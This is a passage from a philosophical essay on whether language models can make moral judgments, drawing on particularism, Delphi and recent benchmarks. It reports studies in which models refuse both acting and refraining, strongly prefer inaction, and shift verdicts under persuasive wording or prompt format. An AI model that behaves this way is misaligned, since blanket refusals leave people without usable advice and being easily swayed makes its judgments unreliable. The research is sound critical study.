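McDowell thought it implausible that "any reasonably adult moral outlook admits of any such codification". He wrote in *Virtue and Reason* that however carefully we drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, goes further and thinks a moral person can do without principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he describes the traditional view, in which a moral person has a stock of sound principles and the skill to apply them.

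His main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would offend someone, and a stronger reason than usual if the company has grown too sombre. A rule that always gave humour the same weight would be wrong in both cases.

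The claim about computers comes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that a system of formal rules could reproduce skilled human behaviour. Programmers at the time tried to write down what an expert knew as facts and rules, but Dreyfus thought much of that knowledge was impossible to write down.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put the two claims together in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but the argument covers any machine:

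1. Moral judgment is not codifiable. No finite list of rules captures it.
2. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, because machines follow lists of instructions from their designers.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgment.

They leave open what judgment requires in place of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit each other. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, and they intend the argument to cover all future AI, in "every possible world where there are minds and morality". Their separate objection, that a machine would not act for the right reasons, does not depend on whether morality can be codified.

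They cite both particularists and philosophers who believe in moral principles to support the claim that morality is uncodifiable. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and the rule-consequentialist Brad Hooker says it can take sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. The claim these philosophers share is weaker than the one the argument needs. Applying rules takes judgment, as Kant's regress shows, but it doesn't follow that no set of rules states the right verdicts.

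The claim about machines has a bigger problem, which is that the rules a trained network follows are not moral rules, as the philosopher Marcello Guarini points out. They include the procedure for adjusting its weights and the equation that turns a unit's inputs into its output. Nobody has to tell the network that cruelty is wrong or that a confused carer is a danger to his wife. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples, and afterwards the designers may be unable to say what distinctions the network draws. A machine might therefore be able to learn a skill that nobody can write down.

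Purves and his colleagues could reply that the finished network is finite. Its weights and program fix how it will respond to any file, so if no finite procedure gives the right verdict in every case, the network will sometimes be wrong. That is true, but a ward sister's brain is finite too, and she is sometimes wrong. If uncodifiability rules out every finite procedure, it seems to exclude her as well, unless her brain does something that no program could imitate, and McDowell's remarks about rules do not show that. On a more plausible version, no list of rules short enough for people to take in would capture good judgment. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, another of Guarini's papers, calls standards of limited length and complexity "surveyable". Good judgment may well have no surveyable rules, but a network with billions of weights does not need any.

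### Pleasure taken in pain

An example shows what holism rules out. Suppose we score situations by how good or bad they are. One person's pleasure alone scores +1, and another person's pain alone scores −2. If the first person takes pleasure in the other's pain, most of us would think this worse than the pain alone, so we score it −3.

| Situation | Our score | Sum of the separate scores | Sum with one extra term |
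|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Another's pain alone | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Pleasure taken in that pain | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Adding the separate scores gives 1 − 2 = −1, which would make the sadist's enjoyment an improvement. To repair this, let p be 1 if there is pleasure and 0 if not, and let h be 1 if there is pain and 0 if not. Then the score is

V = p − 2h − 2ph.

The last part is an *interaction term*, which is zero unless both facts are present. Pleasure now contributes p(1 − 2h), which is +1 when nobody is in pain and −1 when somebody is. The same fact can therefore count for or against an action, as the holist says. A program that can only add fixed scores cannot get all three situations right, but a learner that can also multiply its inputs can find the −2 coefficient from the third example. Neural networks routinely represent such interactions.

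The example also does not show that morality has no principles, since the repaired formula is a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to Dancy. If goodness were simply non-malicious pleasure, pleasure would count in some cases and not others, and we could state which in one short principle.

However, the formula has three numbers and only three scores to match, so it was bound to fit them. It also treats any pleasure that coincides with pain as sadism. A woman enjoying a concert while a stranger across town has a toothache would score −3, so the learner must also know what the pleasure is about. Real situations also have many more features. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and can combine in more than a million ways. If each combination had its own arbitrary score, a learner would need to see every one. It can manage with fewer only if the scores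 follow a pattern.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that our moral judgments must follow a pattern. In their first example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she was right. Later we hear that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion. Each time, we respond to a fact that we can describe without using moral words.

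People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless right acts shared a pattern that descriptive language could capture, however complicated it was. Without such a pattern, they say, one way of extending the word to a new case would be as good as any other. Such a pattern would amount to a principle, so extreme particularism would be false.

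Dancy accepts that an act's moral features depend on its other features. But he thinks a principle that listed every feature of an act would be useless, because an act with exactly those features would almost certainly never occur again. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), a reply to an early draft of the argument, he denies that we could learn only from the kinds of similarity that principles describe. We might learn from typical instances, as children do with birds. Most birds fly, but emus don't and wasps do, and children still learn to tell birds from wasps without a definition. Dancy also points to neural networks, which learn to sort cases without being given a principle.

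There may be a pattern to find even if nobody supplies a principle. A network can match its training examples by memorising them, but if it does well on new cases that are not just copies of old ones, it must have picked up something the cases have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Selim Berker has raised a further difficulty. If no finite function leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, it is hard to say what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

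Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network that classified acts as permissible or impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network received each case one phrase at a time, and it learned much better when he gave it a verdict after each phrase than when he gave one only at the end.

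The network learned to represent the cases as points in a 24-dimensional space without being told which cases resembled one another. Guarini found that the direction in which the points varied most separated the permissible acts from the impermissible ones. He concluded that *contributory standards* described the network better than thoroughgoing holism did. On such a standard, killing always counts against an act, but how much it counts depends on the circumstances, and self-defence can outweigh it. This position lies between Dancy's and a system of exceptionless rules. But the experiment used only two acts and fourteen motives and consequences, and the verdicts came from the training set, so it is better evidence about how a network can represent a pattern than about whether morality has one.

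The outcome of this dispute matters little for machine judgment. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a pattern that a network might learn. If Dancy is right, people learn to judge without one, and his account of how they might do so relies partly on neural networks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser cite Dancy in support of uncodifiability, but a particularist who explains moral learning this way cannot also use uncodifiability to show that no network could judge.

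### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a network called Delphi online and let anyone ask it for moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how Delphi's developers trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1 percent of them, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3, a much larger language model without this training.

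Delphi had learned some of the ways context changes whether an act is acceptable, which fixed rules miss. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it labelled ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, including "during workdays", but as justifiable in a meeting. It did less well on acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry does not.

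Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the site easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and that the institute added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. A person who knew what $15 million could buy would have called that amount wasteful too.

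Someone could still train a better system despite these errors, and later models would give few of the same answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes an objection that better answers would not remove. It faults the Norm Bank as a foundation for moral judgments, and argues that Delphi turns predictions into prescriptions. The model predicts that people would call an act wrong, but its output states that the act *is* wrong. The paper questions whether models should have the standing to prescribe anything, and warns researchers against assuming a future in which people have no part in such decisions.

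Delphi's developers came to agree with their critics in part. They gave the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a more modest title, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. In it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), including the philosopher Regina Rini, describe a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. They found that it handled new cases better than models without special training, but that it remained biased and had limited knowledge of other cultures.

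A person can predict someone else's judgment without making one. A solicitor may tell her client that a certain magistrate will refuse bail, and be right nine times out of ten, without having judged that he ought to refuse it. But predicting may also be how people learn to judge. A new registrar spends her first months trying to work out what the consultant will say. After a few years, she sometimes thinks the consultant is wrong, and is sometimes right. Delphi's developers scored it by human approval, so if it had ever been right when the people checking its answers were wrong, its score would have gone down. Other evaluations have the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

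### Living with the consequences

In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that networks escape his objection to rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as we do unless it shared our needs and emotions and had a body that could be hurt. This is a better argument for premise 3 than uncodifiability is, because people have these needs, emotions and bodies and trained networks don't.

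Through experience, people learn how their decisions turned out. Suppose that three years ago the ward sister agreed to send a man home to a wife who seemed slightly vague, and ten days later he came back after overdosing on his heart tablets. Since then, she has paid attention when relatives seem vague. She learned this from a single case, partly because she had agreed to the discharge and felt terrible about it.

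Training on text gives a language model accounts of many more clinical cases than any nurse could live through, but the sample is unrepresentative. People write up disasters and lucky escapes, but seldom the thousands of discharges after which nothing happened. Medical notes often record a decision in one place and its outcome elsewhere or not at all. The decisions were also all made by other people, and the model receives no information about what happened to the patients it advised on unless someone arranges to provide it.

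A hospital could train the system on its own patients' outcomes. From readmission data, the system would learn that patients who leave on a Friday often return, but not why. The sister learned more from her one bad case because she knew why it had gone badly. Someone, or some system, has to work out why the patients in the data returned.

Some AI systems can learn from consequences. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. They note that learning increasingly takes place while a model is in use, not just during training. Usually the model's weights stay the same, and the surrounding software stores notes for it to read next time. The system is then rather like a locum who reads the handover notes each morning because she remembers nothing of the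 day before. Good notes would tell her about the man with the heart tablets, but whether she would then see the next vague relative as the sister does depends on what she already knows about people. A language model gets that knowledge mostly from training.

The sister also felt terrible. Regret makes people remember a case and be more careful, and a large enough adjustment to a network's weights can have both effects.

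### Correction by ratings and by reasons

Being corrected by others is a large part of experience. The philosopher Paul Churchland observes in *Rules* that even young wolves and baboons, which have no language and could not state a rule, learn to recognise and respect their group's social order because the others punish them if they don't.

Training on ratings is more like this than like what happens between a consultant and a registrar. The rater says which of two answers is better but not why. If a rater prefers Cited to Missed, the reason might be the husband's confusion, the politer tone or the longer explanation, and only many more comparisons can separate these. People also change their choices when they know that an AI will learn from them, according to evidence DeVita cites in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*.

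The consultant gives a reason, "He does her tablets," which the registrar can apply to another patient whose neighbour does her insulin. The registrar can also disagree, perhaps because the district nurse has already put the tablets in a locked dispenser, and the consultant can learn from that. In ordinary training on ratings, the model cannot object that the rater has missed something, so if the rater underrates its answer, training makes the model worse.

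Developers have begun to train on reasons as well. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but this one mostly explains why the company wants the model to behave in certain ways. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and its argument is close to McDowell's. It argues that rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but that they cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions where the stakes are so high that predictability matters more, such as a ban on helping someone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

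The constitution argues that training a model to follow a rule may teach it a broader lesson than its developers intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

Such a document puts values into writing, but it doesn't codify judgment in the sense McDowell rejected, because it doesn't settle what to do in each case. The model has to apply the explanations to new situations, as a person would, and its ability to do so must come largely from its other training. There is some evidence that this can work. In the experiment described earlier, a small set of conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas changed how Claude acted when it faced a dilemma itself.

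Aristotle complains in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that most people take refuge in talk about virtue instead of doing virtuous things, like patients who listen attentively to their doctor and then do nothing he tells them (1105b12–18). A model that had only read its constitution would be in that position. But developers also have the model write answers and then reinforce the ones that fit the constitution, which gives it a kind of practice that changes it. This is closer to Aristotle's habituation than reading is, although a wrong practice answer has no consequences for anyone.

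It is less clear that training gives a model a character. Anyone who has worked with the ward sister for ten years knows roughly what she will do on a bad night, partly because she has chosen many times to make the awkward telephone call. A model's weights are steadier than any person's habits because they stay fixed once training ends, but fixed weights are not the same as a settled disposition, since the same weights can produce a careful adviser or, if the user asks for a character in a story, a reckless one. A good actor can play reckless people too, and we learn what he is like from how he behaves when he isn't acting. To learn whether a model has a settled disposition, we would have to test whether its advice stays sound when a registrar presses it, flatters it or says that the case is only hypothetical.

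### Can others' experience do instead?

DeVita argues that no training on records would be enough. He says a high-stakes decision has a factual side and a moral side, which the decision-maker must combine. He imagines an emergency department without enough staff to treat all the victims of a motorway pile-up at once. The doctors go back and forth between the injuries and the moral claims of the injured, revising their decisions as new patients arrive. DeVita thinks this mixture is too complex to compute because nobody could easily formalise it in text or numbers.

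As it stands, this is the argument from uncodifiability again, and it faces the same reply, that a network can learn from cases nobody has formalised. DeVita also argues that we acquire moral knowledge by living among people, seeing how they react to what we do and slowly learning how our conduct affects them. He calls this *relational moral knowledge* and does not see how a machine could get it, since a machine has no body and no social life.

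DeVita supports this with several recent tragedies. One man poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and relatives of people who died by suicide and murder have sued its developer. He concludes that these systems are incapable of responding to ethically relevant features when the stakes are high. If the allegations are true, the failures were terrible, but they show that the systems were unreliable, not that they were incapable. People with full social lives have also given lethal advice. To support his conclusion, DeVita would need to show that a lack of social experience explains how the systems fail, and that the failures persist as training improves.

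He uses "knowledge" to mean moral experiences and the dispositions they produce, not justified true belief. If the experiences are part of the definition, a machine without them lacks relational moral knowledge by definition, and no test is necessary. But he would still have to show that sound advice, or judgment, requires such knowledge. If only the dispositions matter, training might produce them without the experiences.

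The psychologist M. J. Crockett makes a similar case from Buddhist ethics in *What AI Can't Know* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Lion's Roar*. She argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, that people pass it on "warm hand to warm hand", and that nobody can program compassion. She grants that an AI teacher would have attractions, such as being free of bodily temptations and able to quote any sutra at any hour. But she comments that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", as she did with her teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery.

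The scene shows convincingly that a chatbot cannot replace this teacher. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because Crockett feared losing Halifax rather than any information Halifax had. The essay is also only text, yet a reader who has never met either of them can learn something about attention and regret from it.

People learn a great deal about life from what others tell them. Hospice workers care for dying people without having gone through dying themselves, and many good midwives have never given birth. A young doctor who has never lost anyone learns what not to say to a widower partly by watching older colleagues and partly from what bereaved people have said and written. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of moral knowledge from testimony. If Solomon tells me that a treaty is unjust, I may know this because he told me.

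It adds that philosophers usually treat this sort of knowledge as derivative, since somebody must first have worked out that the treaty was unjust. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills also distinguished moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who knows that the treaty is unjust only because Solomon said so cannot explain what is wrong with it, or tell whether next year's treaty has the same fault. But a machine could meet this standard of understanding. A system that explains why the husband's confusion matters, and infers that it would matter less if a daughter handled the tablets, can do more than repeat testimony.

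A harder objection is that people use their own experience to understand testimony. The young doctor has not been widowed, but she has been lonely and frightened, and this helps her make sense of what widowers say. A language model trained only on text has testimony about loneliness and fear but no experience of either. People blind from birth offer a partial comparison. They learn a good deal about colours from what others say, including which colours look alike, but they also have perceptual experience from their other senses. Their case suggests that someone can learn the structure of an experience from talk without having had it, but it does not show that talk alone would be enough for someone with no experience of any kind.

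Whatever the answer to that question, the discharge case shows a more ordinary gap in what the system knows. The ward sister knows that the nurse who made the note rarely writes in the free text unless she is worried. No training data contains this, because nobody has written it down. An equally wise sister from another hospital would not know it in her first week either, but she would learn it by the end of the month. A system would learn it only if the hospital gave it some way to remember which of that nurse's notes had turned out to matter.

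## Weighing considerations against one another

Suppose the hospital's system has noticed everything in the file that matters. The husband seems confused, and he is in charge of the tablets. His wife, who is 82, is well enough to leave and wants to. She loses some of the strength in her legs with each extra night in hospital, and another patient is waiting for her bed. Some of these facts favour sending her home and others favour keeping her in, so even with a complete list, the registrar still has to weigh them to decide what to do.

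### What weighing adds to a list

Weighing starts with judging how much each consideration matters in this case. The need for the bed may be urgent if the waiting patient is seriously ill, but it may matter very little if another ward has space. Because a consideration's weight can depend on other facts in this way, the image of a pair of scales is slightly misleading, since a kilogram weighs the same whatever is in the other pan.

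Someone who weighs considerations well also sees when one cancels another rather than outweighing it. Suppose I have promised to lend you my car this evening. If my daughter breaks her arm and I need the car to take her to hospital, her need outweighs my promise, but I still owe you an apology and perhaps a taxi fare. If you ring to say that you no longer want the car, my promise no longer has any force and I owe you nothing. I keep the car either way, so someone who knew only my decision could not tell the two cases apart. On the ward, the wife's wish to go home would lose much of its force if she had formed it believing that her husband was managing well.

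The verdict also has to follow from the weighing. An adviser who calls the danger from the tablets decisive and then recommends discharge "on balance" has given a verdict with little connection to the considerations listed.

Weighing is hard to test because close cases have no answer key, and good judges disagree about them. Researchers can assess the reasoning a model writes out, or they can change a detail of a case and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict may or may not reflect good judgment. If the registrar learns that the clock in the patient's room shows the wrong day, she has a reason to worry less about the husband's question. If the nurse had written "spouse" instead of "husband", the danger would be the same, and a judge who changed her mind would be responding only to the wording. A verdict that never changes isn't evidence of good judgment either, since a program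 that reads only the tick boxes would miss both changes. Where the considerations are almost evenly balanced, either verdict may be acceptable, so switching between them matters less.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades what models write in response to 1,000 moral scenarios. In 59 percent of them, the AI advises somebody, such as a person wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the AI has to act, for example when it could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy, almost two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for a good response, each weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something critically important.

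The criteria do not reward either verdict. Another language model reads the response and decides separately whether it meets each criterion. Fourteen models, tested on half the scenarios, satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only about half of those about identifying considerations, reasoning clearly and being helpful. They did worst on what the benchmark calls logical process, which comes closest to weighing because it requires a response to explain how the considerations interact. They averaged 47.9 percent on it, ranging from 26.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1 percent for a large Qwen3 model.

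These marks are better than they look, because even good answers leave many criteria unmet. When experts wrote their own high-quality answers to 30 of the scenarios, the answers averaged only 0.53 out of 1. A second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55, which suggests that the scoring does not favor one verdict.

The main results also concern the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and for many commercial models only a summary of that reasoning was available. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more steps. A senior doctor who weighed everything in her head and put two lines in the notes would do badly on such a test. Some of the failures also come from missing a connection rather than from weighing badly. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the link between relying on the tutor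 and playing worse in the next tournament. A model could get every such link right and still give the danger far too little weight.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates the models. They point out that the philosophers listed what good answers might include, while the models had to answer the dilemma, and nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. So they gave models the philosophers' instructions and had them write criteria for 100 of the cases. The benchmark's automated judge then checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list:

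| Model | Experts' points in the model's list | Score for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three are frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable when they came out, and the other four are small. The frontier models captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the human considerations, which is strong evidence that they can identify what can matter in such cases. But the small models captured nearly as much, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between large and small models shows up only when they have to answer the dilemma. Listing considerations is probably not most of what judgment takes, since I doubt anyone would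 advise the hospital to save money by buying the three-billion-parameter model.

There is also no penalty for writing a longer list, which is more likely to include the right criteria, just as a medical student who writes down every diagnosis she can remember will usually include the right one. In one sample of 100 cases, the experts wrote 2,264 criteria and GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619.

Zhu and Lazar next counted the points that appeared on only one side. They used the 100 cases where the experts seemed to have most to add, and counted a point only if a text-similarity comparison and a separate reading by GPT-5.4 both identified it as unique to one side. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the experts had, a ratio of 2.26. Of the models' extra points, 2,559 fell into a category called "practical wisdom or framing". This category covers such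 things as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps, and has little to do with Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom. Without it, the ratio drops to about 1.6. On consequences and harms, the experts had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the extra material may be advice about reasoning rather than moral considerations.

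In one example, a journalist, Alex, has to decide whether to write an anniversary piece on a favourite band after credible allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4 made the good points that Alex's lifelong devotion to the band might be a source of bias and that Alex should consult an editor. Only the experts observed that another journalist might write the piece if Alex refused, and that the other members of the band may be blameless. The possibility of another journalist writing the piece weakens one reason for refusing, because a refusal would then do less to keep the singer out of the public eye. Recognising that one consideration weakens another is part of weighing them rather than just listing them, though this is only a single case.

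Their third finding is about the criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 of the experts' criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Together they changed 44 percent of the criteria. In a case about refusing medication, one criterion had required the point that refusal "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". The new version requires the response to address the practical implications of declining, including the effect on treatment options and future care. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

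The 44 percent figure depends partly on the judge. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar compared as judges. On a sample of 100 cases, all three agreed that only 23.8 percent of the experts' criteria broke the rule. That is still far more than the 5.8 percent for criteria written by models, so the complaint about the experts is partly right.

The higher scores are harder to interpret, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose to 89.0, about a point below Claude Opus 4.6 and well above Claude Sonnet 4. It seems more likely that the revised test no longer measures much weighing than that small models weigh considerations almost as well as large ones, since a response can "address the practical implications" of something without deciding how much they matter. The experts and the models both weighted their criteria by how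 important each point is to a good answer. Comparing the two sets of weights might have told us more about weighing, but none of the three findings is based on that comparison.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that current models can weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas. They leave open whether a model's recommendation coheres with its weighing. Checking that, they say, would require tests for fallacies and contradictions, which lists of criteria cannot provide. They also note that unless people do the same open-ended analysis, nobody can say whether meeting 60 percent of the criteria is better or worse than human performance. And they allow that a model may do well on these dilemmas but fail in messier settings, where it has to discern for itself what matters, as in the cluttered stories of Kilov and colleagues, or ignore emotional distractors like those of Shaw and colleagues. Whether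 the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its verdict is a separate question.

### The same story told differently

The other method is to change the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 stories from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the stories, and the researchers measured how often the verdicts changed. They also varied the format of the question for 100 of the original stories.

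| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, just the story | 55.0% |

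For comparison, when the models judged the same unaltered story three times, they gave inconsistent verdicts in 8.3 percent of cases on average. The small edits therefore made no clear difference, but changing the point of view did, which is worrying if the facts stayed the same.

But they may not have. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story in the third person can change how deliberate an act seems. The first-person versions also removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", which is a different question from the forum's. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would use the forum's word for him.

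One of the persuasive sentences raises a similar doubt. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious, and he ended his account by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the ending was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The quarrel is the same, but a man who upsets his girlfriend and doesn't question his own behavior is perhaps a little more to blame than one who does. A human reader might well react the same way.

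The changes in format are better evidence of bad weighing, because where the instructions appear has no bearing on who is at fault. Moving them changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's. These rates are not directly comparable with those for the edited stories, because the format test used equal numbers of stories with each verdict. Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault are much less common on the forum and much less stable, so the test contained more close cases than ordinary use would. Part of the jump to 55 percent also has an explanation other than bad weighing. Without instructions to assign blame, the models often gave practical advice, and in about a fifth of cases they gave no verdict.

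Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models that write out their reasoning at length before answering still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts on a larger version of the format test.

### Saying no to both

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often answer no both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from it. For example, suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Answering no to both "Should you leave the call to help?" and "Should you stay on the call and not help?" gives you no usable advice.

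*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. Later studies reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent forms and added everyday cases from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing a question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

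The models also showed a strong omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. People have this bias too, but in questions about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

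Omission bias is not always a mistake. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and an adviser who cannot see the patient has some reason to be wary of recommending drastic steps. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that people constantly rely on biases and rules of thumb, often successfully. But what counts as doing nothing can be arbitrary. Doing nothing sends the woman home if the ward has already booked her transport, and keeps her in if it hasn't. The danger from the tablets is the same in both cases, so an adviser who favours inaction as such will sometimes give the wrong advice.

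The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In the last study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but a version with only the initial training on text did not, and neither did a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. So predicting text does not inevitably produce the instability, and different training might remove it.

A model's verdict also depends on how researchers ask the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, but it may also favour the word "no" or the option printed second. Huang separated these influences by changing the order of the options and replacing the words with labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off showed the largest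 apparent bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, and nearly all of it came from the word and its position. With reasoning on, the bias shrank to about −0.2. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Luna hardly reacted to the words, but it tended to choose the affirmative verdict whatever its label. Earlier, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" alone affected the answers.

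Huang then removed the labels and had the models write in their own words what they would do. A separate model recorded which of the two courses they had chosen. These decisions agreed closely with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses (median correlation 0.87), and the ratings stayed fairly stable when the scale and wording changed. The models apparently had a steady ranking of the options that the yes-or-no format obscured. This is compatible with the 55 percent in the Reddit study, because Huang's models had to choose between two courses of action, while the models in the Reddit study received a story and no question about blame. The hospital should therefore ask for written advice on whether to keep the patient or send her home, rather than a yes or a no.

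### When the change should matter

A stable ranking may still be insensitive to the facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They varied them in up to three ways: stating the benefit explicitly ("to prevent greater loss of life"), describing the suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. They gave each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the question forms and orders so that format effects would largely average out.

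Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people shifted by similar amounts: 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models, by contrast, shifted most in response to explicit benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases.

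Sauter and Schirmer's study shows that models respond to context, but not that they respond well. They call all three variations morally relevant, but only the one about relationships clearly changes a fact. Anyone who understood the story already knew that killing the leader would save lives and that hostages are frightened. A judge who changes her mind when somebody mentions the screams may have grasped the suffering properly for the first time, or she may simply be easy to manipulate. Even the relationship variation has no agreed right answer. Most people think a father may do things for his own child that he may not do for a stranger, while a strict utilitarian would say that the child's life counts the same as anyone else's. The study also has no control condition with irrelevant changes, such as a remark about the weather, so we cannot tell how much less those would have shifted the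 models' judgments.

The researchers could also raise or lower this sensitivity in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adding a vector to its internal activations as it ran. A system can still have its own way of weighing considerations even if anyone can adjust it like this. Drinking alcohol will change how much a registrar cares about risk, but she still has her own view of risk when she is sober.

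### Is an unsteady judge still a judge?

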